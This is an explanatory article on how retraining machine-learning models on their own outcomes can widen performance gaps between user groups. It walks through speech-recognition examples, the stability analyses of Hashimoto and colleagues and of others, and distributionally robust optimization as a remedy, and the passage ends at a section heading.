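# Runaway feedback and representation disparity in repeated algorithmic decisions

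## How retraining on a system's own results can widen a gap between groups

Organizations use machine-learning models, programs that derive predictions from examples, to transcribe speech, screen job applicants, price loans and assign police patrols. They commonly retrain these models on newer data, some of which exists, or looks the way it does, because of what the earlier model did. Researchers call this a feedback loop. This matters for fairness because a group that a system serves slightly worse at the start may fall further behind with each round of retraining, even if its members have not changed and nobody intended the result.

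Two papers have shaped the subject. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models users who stop using a service that works badly for them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police departments that send patrols where earlier patrols found crime.

### A speech recognizer over two rounds

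Suppose 1,000 people use a speech recognizer, 900 with a majority accent and 100 with a minority accent. It gets 5% of words wrong for the majority and 15% for the minority. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the share of each group that quits in each period equals its error rate, and that nobody new joins. After one period, 855 majority and 85 minority users remain, so the minority has fallen from 10% of users to 9%. The company now retrains on recordings from the people who stayed. The new model has fewer minority recordings to learn from, so it fits that accent a little worse, and the minority's error rate rises to, say, 17% while the majority's stays at 5%. After the next period, about 812 majority and 71 minority users remain, the minority share is 8%, and a second retraining raises the minority's error rate to, say, 19%. The gap in error rates has grown from 10 to 14 percentage points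 without any change in the company's method.

These numbers are invented. The departures follow from the quitting rule, but the rise from 15% to 17% to 19% is an assumption, and the result depends mostly on it. A real recognizer trained on millions of recordings might lose almost no accuracy when a group's share drops from 10% to 9%.

In speech recognition, at least the initial gap between groups has been measured. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports tests of recognizers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average word error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American, 21% for Yakama and 23% for ChicanX speakers. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), error rates were 1.5 to 2 times as high for second-language English as for native English, probably because of the training data, according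 to the paper.

### Why a tenth of the data has little pull

In this literature, a *group* is a set of people, such as the residents of a district, whose treatment by a system is compared with that of others. *Risk* is a model's average loss, or error, on a population or one group. Models are usually trained by choosing the version with the lowest average loss on the data. This method is known in the papers as empirical risk minimization (ERM), or more plainly as *average-loss training*.

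With two groups, the quantity that training minimizes is

average risk = (share of group 1 × risk of group 1) + (share of group 2 × risk of group 2).

For the recognizer above, the average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6%. A model with 4% error for the majority and 20% for the minority averages 5.6%, so training on average loss would select it even though the minority's error is five points higher. Because the majority is nine times as large, a one-point drop in its error outweighs any rise of less than nine points in the minority's.

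Hashimoto and colleagues give a starker example. 90% of users are at −1 on a line and 10% are at +1. The model must choose one point for everyone, and each user's loss is their distance from it. At the midpoint, 0, everyone's loss is 1. At −1, the majority's loss is 0 and the minority's is 2, so the average is only 0.2. Training to minimize average loss therefore chooses −1, the same point it would choose if the minority did not exist. If the loss is the squared distance instead, the best point is the mean, −0.8, so the minority affects the result, but only in proportion to its size.

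Both examples assume that serving one group better means serving the other worse. A model flexible enough to fit both accents reduces this trade-off, but it still needs enough recordings of each.

A *representation disparity* occurs when average risk is low but risk is high for a group that makes up a small share of the data. *Disparity amplification* is the growth of the gap between groups from one round of retraining to the next. A representation disparity is not itself evidence that the gap is growing.

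Developers can also miss a disparity when the affected group makes up little of the data, because its errors barely change the overall error rate. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points to VoxPopuli, a speech collection in which accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. If a new model's error rate were 10 percentage points higher than the old model's on those hours and the same elsewhere, the overall error rate would rise by less than 0.2 points.

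### Three routes into the next training set

In the recognizer's case, the model's errors changed who stayed in the data. At least one large product has this link between users and training data. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company trains its models on customers' interactions with its voice assistant, and needs a diverse range of customers for the assistant to handle accents and dialects.

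Whether badly served speakers leave is less certain. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Asked how they cope when recognition fails, 49.8% said they stop using the technology, ranging from 36.1% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. This is weaker evidence of leaving than it looks, because the survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers and all its participants reported regular use of voice technology, so some of them presumably stop for the moment and come back later.

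In Atlanta, 58.1% of participants said they change the way they speak when the system fails. If recordings of this altered speech enter the training set, the data will include the group but not its ordinary speech, and counting users would not reveal the loss. Collecting voice samples could be a simple remedy, since 75.5% of those who answered said they would provide them to improve recognition.

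Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone observes, even when no one has left the system. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An employer sees the work only of the people it hired, and, as Ensign and colleagues stress, a patrol discovers crime only where it patrols. This *selective observation* makes some errors harder to correct than others. A lender that wrongly judges a group to be good risks will soon see defaults and correct itself, but one that wrongly judges the group to be bad risks will make few loans to its members and have few chances to discover the mistake.

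Finally, a model can produce labels or content that are later used to train its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image tagger trained on pictures of female health workers. There are two nurses for every doctor, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, so a tagger that picks the likeliest label will label every picture "nurse". If users post new pictures with these labels and the developer adds them to the training data, more than two-thirds of the next dataset will be labelled "nurse". A tagger that assigned the labels at random, in a two-to-one ratio, would leave the proportion unchanged.

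OpenAI trained the speech recognizer *whisper-large-v3* on 1 million hours of weakly labeled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The card reports 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across many languages. It also reports uneven accuracy across accents and dialects, but gives no figures that would show whether large-v2's mistakes on particular accents carried over.

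### A classification of loops

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system next time | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant |
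| ML model | Which examples enter the training or test data | A lender sees repayment only on loans it granted |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The recorded traits of the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

Users leaving is an example of the sampling loop, and selective observation is an example of the ML model loop. Labels from an earlier model also fit best under the ML model loop because they change the training set directly, although Pagan and colleagues' examples of that loop all concern selective observation. Several loops can operate at once, and lending may involve all five. Retraining does not create an ML model loop if the same new examples would enter the dataset whatever the model decided.

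Not every feedback loop widens a gap. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform initially underestimates one group's interest in a video, but clicks on its recommendations gradually correct the error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. In a self-negating loop, for example, a hospital predicts that a patient will return and arranges follow-up care, which may prevent the return.

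### Gaps that persist, level off or run away

What happens over many rounds depends on how much of the gap each round passes on. Write g for the gap in one round, and let

next g = a × g.

If a gap starts at 10 points and each round multiplies it by a = 0.9, it shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and is about 1.2 after twenty rounds. If a is 1.1, it grows to 11, then 12.1, and is about 67 after twenty rounds. If a is 1, it stays at 10.

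A gap of zero is a *fixed point* in all these cases, meaning that a round of retraining leaves it unchanged. With a at 0.9 this fixed point is *stable*, because small disturbances die out. With a at 1.1 it is *unstable*, because they grow. A chance gap of 0.1 points then passes 10 points after 49 rounds, so a system can start with no gap and still develop a large one. With several groups, a is replaced by a matrix that describes how a small change in each group's numbers carries over to the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues apply the corresponding test: the fixed point is stable if the matrix's largest eigenvalue (the largest factor by which it stretches a change, ignoring sign) is below one, and unstable if it is above one.

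A stable system can still be unfair, however. Suppose each round passes on 0.9 of the gap but also adds 2 points, perhaps because new recordings always come mostly from the majority. The gap then climbs from 10 towards a stable fixed point of 20, since 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. It is 11 after one round and 11.9 after two, compared with 11 and 12.1 for the gap that grows without limit. With only a few rounds of noisy data, nobody could tell which of the two gaps would level off.

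Researchers have found all three patterns. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The average gap between a standard accent and the worst-served accent ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it declined significantly on only two of the datasets. This is an example of persistence, but with large swings between systems. On one dataset, the error for a minority accent rose by 65 points from one system to a later one.

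In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the gap grows to a limit. Users leave a platform whenever it does not recommend a certain item to them, and one group is on average less interested in the item. That group falls from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stays there. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on bias amplification when models label some of the training data. If each round adds m human-labeled examples and k model-labeled ones, the total amplification cannot exceed (m + k)/m times the bias that a single training run can add. With one human label for every four model labels, the limit is five times that amount.

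*Runaway feedback* is amplification that continues until one group or place receives nearly all the data or attention, regardless of the true rates. Ensign and colleagues prove that it occurs in a model with two districts where the only data are crimes that patrols discover. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second district, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them there.

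Growth by a constant factor cannot continue forever, because a group's share of the data cannot fall below zero. Pagan and colleagues point out that, in general, such limits can stabilize a loop that amplifies its inputs. An unstable system may therefore settle at a different fixed point, possibly one with no minority group left.

The general theory of retraining under feedback is called performative prediction. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) restates its basic result, that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if a certain factor, much like the 0.9 above, is below one. Retraining can diverge if the result's assumptions fail. One assumption often fails because decisions follow a cutoff, as when doctors treat every patient above a certain risk, and a stable model may then not exist. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable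 Signals* that a suitably adjusted form of retraining can converge even when the model strongly influences the data, provided that the data also contain a signal the model does not disturb. These results concern whether the model settles down, which it can do while one group is much worse off than another.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

With a mathematical model, researchers can prove what follows from their assumptions and see which assumptions matter. The proof by Ensign and colleagues holds for their two modeled districts, but it doesn't show how closely any police department resembles them. Simulations can handle more complicated rules and start from real data, but researchers still have to decide how people respond. In the platform simulation, for example, the researchers made users leave when they got no recommendation.

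Experiments can test such a response directly, but usually for only a single step. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers whether they would keep using an autocomplete system, then simulated how the gap would grow over time, because a live test over many rounds would have cost too much. Field records can show that a gap exists in systems people use, and whether it has changed, but they seldom isolate the cause. Metzger and colleagues compared speech recognizers from eight organizations with different training data, so a gap that persists across them could reflect feedback, scarce recordings or a lack of testing. They emphasize the lack of testing. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that the developers reported took any account of accent diversity.

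## A model of users who leave when they are served badly

The speech recognizer example included the assumption that the minority's error rate rises after each retraining. Hashimoto and colleagues instead derive such a rise from two rules, one for how users come and go and one for how the company retrains. They find that one group can end up with fewer users and a higher error rate than another even if the two start out equal in both.

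### How the numbers change from round to round

Users belong to *latent* groups, meaning that the company knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. In each round, everyone uses the current model and suffers some loss. A *retention function*, written ν, gives the share of users who stay, depending on the risk they face. It falls as risk rises and is the same for every group. A fixed number of newcomers, b, joins each group in every round, however good or bad the service is. So for each group,

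next users = current users × ν(risk) + b.

In the paper's notation, this is λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(θ(t))) + bₖ, where λₖ is the expected number of users in group k, Rₖ is the group's risk, θ is the model, ν is the fraction of users who stay at a given risk, and bₖ is the expected number of new users. The company then collects data from these users, in proportion to each group's size, and retrains the model to minimize average loss on that round's data alone. If it also kept earlier data, a departing group's share of the training data would shrink more slowly.

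The recognizer example used the retention function ν(x) = 1 − x, because the share of users who quit equaled the error rate. Suppose 900 majority and 100 minority newcomers arrive each round, and the error rates stay at 5% and 15%. A group stops growing when departures match arrivals, so the majority settles at 900/0.05 = 18,000 users and the minority at 100/0.15 ≈ 667. The minority is then less than 4% of users despite being 10% of newcomers, even without retraining. Retraining completes the feedback loop by making the error rates depend on the mix of users.

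The newcomers also give each group a minimum size. In this example, the minority can never fall below 100 users, so its share of the data can approach zero only if the other group becomes much larger.

### Two equal clusters that drift apart

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulated classification task. Two clusters of points on a plane represent the two groups. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 newcomers per round, and retention is one minus the error rate. One straight boundary classifies both clusters well. Each cluster's best boundary does slightly better on that cluster but classifies only half of the other cluster correctly.

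At first, average-loss training finds the shared boundary, and accuracy is high and similar for both groups. After 500 rounds, the data contain almost nobody from one group, and its accuracy has collapsed. In most runs, little changes for about 300 rounds, and then that group's accuracy falls quickly.

"Almost nobody" here refers to the losing cluster's share of users. With half of its members leaving each round and 1,000 arriving, the losing cluster would level off at about 2,000 users. If the winning cluster's error rate fell to 1%, it would grow towards 100,000.

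The setup favors neither group at the start, so the first imbalance must come from chance. The number of users in each round is random, and a group with an expected size of 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The particular points in the sample vary too. The fitted boundary therefore tilts slightly towards one cluster, that cluster keeps slightly more of its users, and the next boundary tilts slightly further. These random differences accumulate because the equal split is unstable.

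### The condition for instability

Hashimoto and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the matrix for the eigenvalue test at any fixed point of the model. With some of its terms collected into single letters, it is

diag(ν(R)) − diag(λ ν′(R)) · G H⁻¹ Gᵀ · S,

and the fixed point is unstable if the largest eigenvalue is above one. The notation "diag" means a matrix with the listed values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The other parts measure the following:

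- ν(R) is each group's retention rate. If risks never changed, a surplus of 100 users would shrink to 100 × ν(R) in the next round, because only that share of them would stay.
- ν′(R) is the slope of the retention function, or how sharply retention falls when risk rises. It is negative, so the minus sign turns the second term into an addition. λ is the number of users to whom the slope applies.
- G contains each group's gradient, which is the rate at which the group's risk changes as the model's parameters move.
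- H is the curvature of the average risk around the best model. If the curvature is low, a small change in the mix of users can move the best model a long way.
- S turns changes in head counts into changes in shares, because only shares affect training.

The second term, read from right to left, describes the feedback loop. A change in group sizes changes each group's share of users, the new shares change the model, the new model changes each group's risk, and the new risks change who stays.

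The condition becomes simpler when K groups have equal numbers and equal risk R. According to Corollary 1, such a fair fixed point is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ > K × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

The left side measures how much the groups' risks change when the mix changes. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the share of users who leave in each round. At a fixed point, newcomers replace this same share, and because they arrive in equal numbers from each group, they pull the mix back towards equality. Dividing by −ν′(R) makes the right side small when users are sensitive to risk. The equal split is therefore fragile when groups want different models, when few users turn over, and when small differences in quality affect who stays. The result requires a strongly convex loss, which has a single best model that changes smoothly with the data.

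### Estimating a mean

The smallest example again puts the two groups at −1 and +1, but now they are equal in size. A user's loss is the squared distance from the model's single number θ, and retention is exp(−loss). The best θ is the mean, 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1, so about 37% (1/e) of each group stays.

At θ = 0, the two gradients are 2 and −2, and the curvature H is 2 (the paper prints 1/2, its inverse). The matrix G H⁻¹ Gᵀ has the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and its largest eigenvalue is 4. The other side of the condition is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, because K is 2, the share leaving is 1 − 1/e and the slope of retention is −1/e. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the equal split is unstable.

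The corollary does not say how fast the groups separate, but a few lines of algebra do. Let the group at +1 be larger than its equilibrium size by a small fraction g, and the group at −1 smaller by the same fraction. The mean then moves from 0 to g. The loss of the group at +1 falls to (1 − g)², or about 1 − 2g, and its retention rises to about (1/e)(1 + 2g). Multiplying this by the group's size, 1 + g, and dropping the tiny terms in g² gives (1/e)(1 + 3g). The other group's result is the same with a minus sign, and newcomers add equally to both. So

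next g = (3/e) × g ≈ 1.10 × g.

When 1,000 new users join each group every round, the equal split has 1,582 users in each group. If chance shifts these numbers to 1,598 and 1,566, the next round has about 1,600 and 1,565, so the gap grows from 32 users to 35. After about 23 rounds, the gap is ten times its original size. Which group ends up larger depends only on the direction of the first disturbance.

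Having more users delays runaway feedback but does not prevent it. With 100 times as many users, random fluctuations are a tenth as large relative to the groups, but the gap grows 10% per round and makes up that difference in the same 23 rounds.

The process ends with the model at the mean of one group. That group has no loss, so nobody leaves and it gains 1,000 users each round. The other group has a loss of 4 and keeps only about 2% of its users each round, so almost all its members are new arrivals.

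The growth factor also depends on how sensitive users are to loss. If retention is exp(−c × loss), the same algebra gives (1 + 2c) × exp(−c).

| Sensitivity c | Share who stay at the equal split | Factor applied to a small gap each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.10 |
| 1.26 | 28% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.68 |

The gap grows fastest at c = 0.5. It still grows, but more slowly, when users are more patient. The equal split becomes stable only when c is above about 1.26, because more than 70% of users then leave in every round and evenly divided newcomers reset the mix before an imbalance can build up.

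Even then, the equal split is stable only against small disturbances. If c = 2 and a service already has 9,000 users in one group and 1,000 in the other, with 1,000 newcomers joining each group per round, the mean is 0.8. The larger group then has a loss of only 0.04 and keeps 92% of its users, while the smaller group keeps almost none. In the next round the groups have about 9,300 and 1,000 users, and the gap continues to widen. High turnover therefore may not correct a user base that was lopsided from the start.

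### Estimating a median

The problem is worse with plain distance than with squared distance, because the best choice is now the median. When the groups are equal in size, every point between −1 and +1 gives the same average loss, including the fair point 0, where each group has a loss of 1. One extra user at −1 moves the best choice to −1, which lowers that group's loss to 0 and raises the other's to 2.

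No retention function can stabilize this example. Any function that falls as risk rises keeps more of the group with zero loss than of the group with a loss of 2, so a group that starts ahead by one user is soon ahead by many. High turnover stabilized the mean example because a small imbalance in the data caused only a small imbalance in losses, whereas here even the smallest imbalance causes the largest possible difference in losses.

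Hashimoto and colleagues also simulate estimating a median for three groups located at the corners of a triangle. When training minimizes average loss, the only stable fixed points are the corners, where one group dominates the data. They use the same task to test their proposed remedy, distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

Most real models respond less smoothly than a mean, but do not jump from one group's optimum to the other's because of a single user. Still, the examples show that the choice of loss function, which engineers usually make for technical reasons, can determine whether a fair starting point lasts.

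### What makes people leave or arrive

The model assumes that whether users leave depends on their group's average loss, which is plausible for a speech recognizer. It fits lending less well. An applicant who is given a loan by mistake counts as an error for the lender but has good reason to come back, while an applicant who is correctly rejected may not come back.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, keep the rule of retention plus newcomers but allow other reasons for leaving. In one version, people stay if the system favors the qualified members of their group over the unqualified ones. The exact reason for leaving matters less than one general property, that a group's retention rises with its share of the data while the other group's falls. If two groups start in the same ratio as their newcomers and are growing,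 this property ensures that once their shares start to change, they keep changing in the same direction.

For a classifier that applies one cutoff to both groups, under some conditions on the data, Zhang and colleagues also calculate where the movement ends:

long-run ratio of group a to group b = (newcomers a / newcomers b) × (share of b leaving / share of a leaving).

The recognizer example fits this formula. New users arrive at a ratio of 9 majority members to 1 minority member, and the minority leaves at three times the majority's rate, so the user base settles at 27 to 1. The disparity levels off at that ratio, and it becomes runaway feedback only if the favored group almost stops losing members.

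This limit depends on the steady supply of newcomers. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no newcomers. Two groups, with values 1 and 0, start with 70% and 30% of the users. The model predicts the mean, and in each round the larger group's share rises by a tenth of the difference between the groups' losses. That share goes from 70% to 74%, 79%, 85%, 91% and 99.8%. In the sixth round the minority is gone, and the model is then stable in the sense of performative prediction.

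In practice, arrivals probably depend on quality too, since people hear from friends whether a product works for them. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with a "popular" and a "niche" class of users. Each correct guess of a user's class makes that class more likely to visit, and each wrong guess makes it less likely. The system learns quickly, while users change their habits slowly. Shashidhar and colleagues prove that the two classes cannot drop out together. When the classes look similar to the system, it starts to lose its niche users if the popular class's share of the population is above a threshold.

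The threshold can be lower than one half. In one simulation it is 35%, so niche users disappear even though they make up half of the population. The threshold also changes with visiting habits. In another simulation with equal classes, it starts at 53% and both classes visit more often at first, so the system appears to serve both well in the early rounds. By the time their visiting rates have risen from 50% to about 60% and 51%, the threshold has dropped to 49%. The niche class then starts to leave and eventually disappears.

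Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. They counted users as lost after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. The theory predicts this difference, but people with niche tastes may differ in other ways, such as how many music services they already use. The logs contain no evidence that retraining widened the difference. The researchers' model, fitted to the data, did predict the loss of niche users, but they had assumed the rule for how users respond.

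### Whether one model has to serve everyone

The instability that Hashimoto and colleagues describe comes from a conflict between groups. If a single model is the best possible for every group, all the gradients in G are zero. The matrix then contains only the retention rates, which are below one, so the fixed point is stable. A large speech recognizer that can tell accents apart may come close to being such a model.

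The stability results assume unlimited samples, so they leave out such a recognizer's need for data from each group. A simple calculation suggests that scarce data alone has a milder effect. Suppose each group's error rate is 5% + 3/√n, where n is its own number of users, and the fraction of its users who quit each round equals that error rate. One group gets 1,000 newcomers per round and the other gets 100. If both start with one round of newcomers, their error rates are about 14% and 35%. After many rounds, the groups settle at about 13,100 and 570 users, with error rates of 7.6% and 17.6%. The smaller group's share of users has fallen from 9% to 4%, but the gap in error rates has halved.

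The error formula is invented, but there is no runaway feedback under any formula in which error falls no faster than in proportion to 1/n, because each group then has one stable size. A shrinking share is therefore weak evidence that a group's service is getting worse. To find out whether it is, one has to measure the group's error rate.

*Stay or Stray* reaches the related conclusion that if the typical features of the two classes point in opposite directions, in a precise geometric sense, a simple classifier can tell them apart and both classes stay, whatever their sizes.

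*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead treats accuracy as biological fitness. Groups that the model predicts better than average grow as a share of the population, and the others shrink. If the company never retrains the model, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually takes over. Overall accuracy rises along the way, but only because the people who remain are easier to predict. With retraining, unlimited data and the best possible classifier, an equilibrium in which several groups survive may exist, but it is unstable.

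Their results for less ideal conditions are more surprising. Limited data, noisy labels and the loss functions that engineers substitute for raw error can all make coexistence stable, so imperfect training can preserve groups that perfect training would drive out. A proof of instability under ideal training therefore may not apply to the systems people actually build.

Saig and Rosenfeld also point out a problem for fairness audits. At any equilibrium of their model, all surviving groups receive equal accuracy. Equal error rates among current users may therefore mean that the system treats everyone equally, or that it has already lost the people it served badly. To tell which, an auditor would need data on former users or people who never joined.

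### When users can switch to a rival

People who leave disappear in the original model, but in a market they may go to a competitor, which then receives their data. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several services at once. Each group shifts towards the service with the lowest risk for its members, and each service adjusts its model to its current users. Under these dynamics, the average risk across the whole population never rises. Apart from fragile special cases, the only stable outcomes are segmented, meaning that each group uses only one service.

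The mean example shows why competition can help. Suppose two services both start at 0, with both groups split evenly between them. This is unstable, as before, but now one service drifts towards −1 and the other towards +1, and both groups end up with no loss. The same kind of instability that drives one group away from a single service makes two services specialize.

Some groups may still be served badly. Suppose there are two services and three groups, which are best served at 0, 1 and 2.5 and make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the population. In the better stable outcome, one service settles at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 2.5 for the small one, which has no loss. In a worse outcome, one service settles at 0 and the other at 1.5, serving the groups at 1 and 2.5 together. No group would gain by switching, so this outcome is also stable, but the smallest group now has a squared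 loss of 1. Dean and colleagues also simulated 50 groups while adding services one at a time. Average risk fell, but some groups were worse off after a service was added.

Companies that compete for users may also neglect a small group because serving it would win them fewer users. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023), each company tries to win as many users as possible. Suppose there are three companies and a set of people who look identical to their models, of whom 80% need answer A and 20% need answer B. If all three companies offer A, each wins a third of these people. A company that switched to B would win only 20%, so none does. If the split were 60 to 40, a company that switched would win 40%, which is more than a third. When there are two possible answers and users always pick a company that gives them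 the right one if they can, the minority gets served only if its share of such a set is larger than one divided by the number of companies.

As a result, better data can leave more people badly served. In one example, better data reduce the error rate that a single company could achieve from 40% to 30%, but the share of people whom no company serves correctly rises from zero to 10% because the companies agree more often. More competitors would lower the threshold for serving a minority in this model, but *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) finds that too many competitors, like too few, can reduce overall prediction quality.

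All of this assumes that people choose at least roughly by quality. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) let some users pick a service at random. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) replace random choice with loyalty. With a certain probability, a user goes to a favorite service regardless of quality, and otherwise to the one most accurate for them.

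If loyalty decides at least half of the choices, a service can end up with a model that is excellent for its own followers but arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though some model would work well for everyone. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap. The service cannot learn to serve outsiders because it rarely gets data on them, and they stay away because it serves them badly. The people harmed are those who have to change services, for example because their usual one closes or raises its prices.

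Narang and colleagues propose that a service query its rivals' models and train partly on the answers. In a test that used US census data to predict whether people had a job, a service that did so raised its accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to 78%, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone. In a further test, around 50 queries produced most of the gain. The service needs a representative sample of people to ask about and some idea of which rival serves whom, although the method still helped when some queries went to the wrong rival. The researchers created the loyalties artificially, by grouping people with similar features, so it remains unclear how often real markets fall into the trap.

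## Training for the worst-served group without knowing who is in it

When a model is trained to minimize average loss, a group that loses users has less influence over the next model. A company that knew each user's group could instead measure every group's risk and train to lower the highest. Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which does not require knowing the groups. It trains a model to minimize the worst-case average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one.

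### Why group labels are missing

The law sometimes prevents the collection of demographic data. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that US rules generally forbid creditors to ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex, yet regulators still require fair lending. European data protection law restricts the collection of similar details. Many people also keep them private. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite a figure of 14% for teenage users who share complete profiles on Meta.

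Even a company that is free to ask users which groups they belong to has to know which groups to ask about. A speech recognizer might work worst for older speakers of one regional dialect, and no standard form has a box for that group.

### A ball of possible populations

Suppose each person in the data gets a weight, and the weights average 1. Equal weights describe the observed population, while other weights describe a population with the same people in different proportions. Giving a group's members a large weight and everyone else a weight of zero leaves only that group. A model that does well under every weighting in some large set therefore does well for every group whose weighting is in the set, whoever its members are.

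Write P for the observed distribution, Q for the reweighted one and w for the weights. The chi-square divergence measures how far Q is from P:

D(Q‖P) = average over P of (w − 1)².

The *chi-square ball* of radius r around P is the set of distributions whose divergence from P is at most r. The *robust loss* of a model is its highest average loss over the distributions in this ball, and DRO chooses the model with the lowest robust loss.

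The ball has to be large enough to contain the smallest group that needs protection. Suppose that group has a share a of the population. Its weights cannot exceed 1/a, and they average 1, so the average of w² is at most 1/a. Expanding the square gives

D = average of w² − 1 ≤ 1/a − 1.

A ball of radius 1/a − 1 therefore contains the group, so the group's risk cannot exceed the robust loss. For a 10% group that shares no data points with the rest, the weights are 10 for members and 0 for others. The divergence is then 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, which is exactly the radius 1/0.1 − 1.

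Hashimoto and colleagues' Proposition 2 uses the larger radius, (1/a − 1)². Their proof replaces (w − 1)² with its largest possible value for everyone. That value is 81 in this example, although (w − 1)² is only 1 for nine people in ten. They do not give the smaller radius or the comparison below.

| Share of the group | 1/a − 1 | (1/a − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
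| 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The squared radius is too small to contain a group with more than half of the population, but this does no harm in practice because the smallest group determines the radius. For small groups, the squared radius is larger than necessary. A ball of radius r contains every subset with a share of at least 1/(1 + r), so a radius of 81, meant for a 10% group, also covers the worst 1.2% of the data, many of which may be errors.

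### Training with a threshold

Nobody has to search through all the weightings. The robust loss equals the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

√(1 + r) × √(average of [loss − η]₊²) + η,

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into zero. This *dual* form ignores every loss below the threshold and squares the excess of every loss above it.

One half of the equality has a short proof. For any weights in the ball, the average loss under Q is η plus the average of w × (loss − η). Dropping the negative terms can only raise this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the result is at most η + √(average of w²) × √(average of [loss − η]₊²), where the average of w² is at most 1 + r. So even a badly chosen threshold gives a valid upper bound on each group's risk. Hashimoto and colleagues print √(1 + 2r) instead of √(1 + r), which would be right if the divergence were defined with an extra factor of one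 half. With their definition, it only makes the bound looser.

To train a model, an engineer fixes a threshold η and minimizes the average of [loss − η]₊² by ordinary gradient descent. Each example's gradient is weighted in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η, so examples below the threshold have no effect on the update. The engineer then computes the full expression and tries another η. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best threshold. For neural networks, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest treating η as a hyperparameter.

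The earlier example, with 90% of users at −1 and 10% at +1, shows the effect. Each user's loss is their distance from the chosen point.

| Training | Chosen point | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Threshold 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Threshold 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Threshold 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With r = 9, the full expression is lowest at a threshold of 1, where it equals 1, the actual loss of both groups, so the bound is exact. If the threshold is 1.5, all losses are below it at every point between −0.5 and 0.5, and training does not favor any of these points over the others. If the radius is below about 1.8, no weighting in the ball can raise the minority to half of the population, and DRO returns −1, as average-loss training does.

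Moving from −1 to 0 makes nine people one unit worse off each and a tenth person one unit better off. Hashimoto and colleagues justify such trades by the philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which holds that a fair arrangement does the most for the worst-off group. Rawls also held that such an arrangement lasts because minorities consent to it and help to maintain it, which in a model of users means that they stay. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the objections to Rawls, and they leave the debate open. Altham (1973) objected to the focus on an abstract worst-off group instead of actual groups or individuals. This objection applies to DRO, whose worst-off group is whatever set of people has high losses. Mueller and colleagues (1974) objected that the principle implies extreme risk aversion. Harsanyi (1975) preferred a utilitarianism with diminishing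 returns, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. The row for threshold 0 roughly illustrates Harsanyi's alternative. Squaring the losses gives large ones more weight, but the model still ends up much closer to the majority.

### From one round to many

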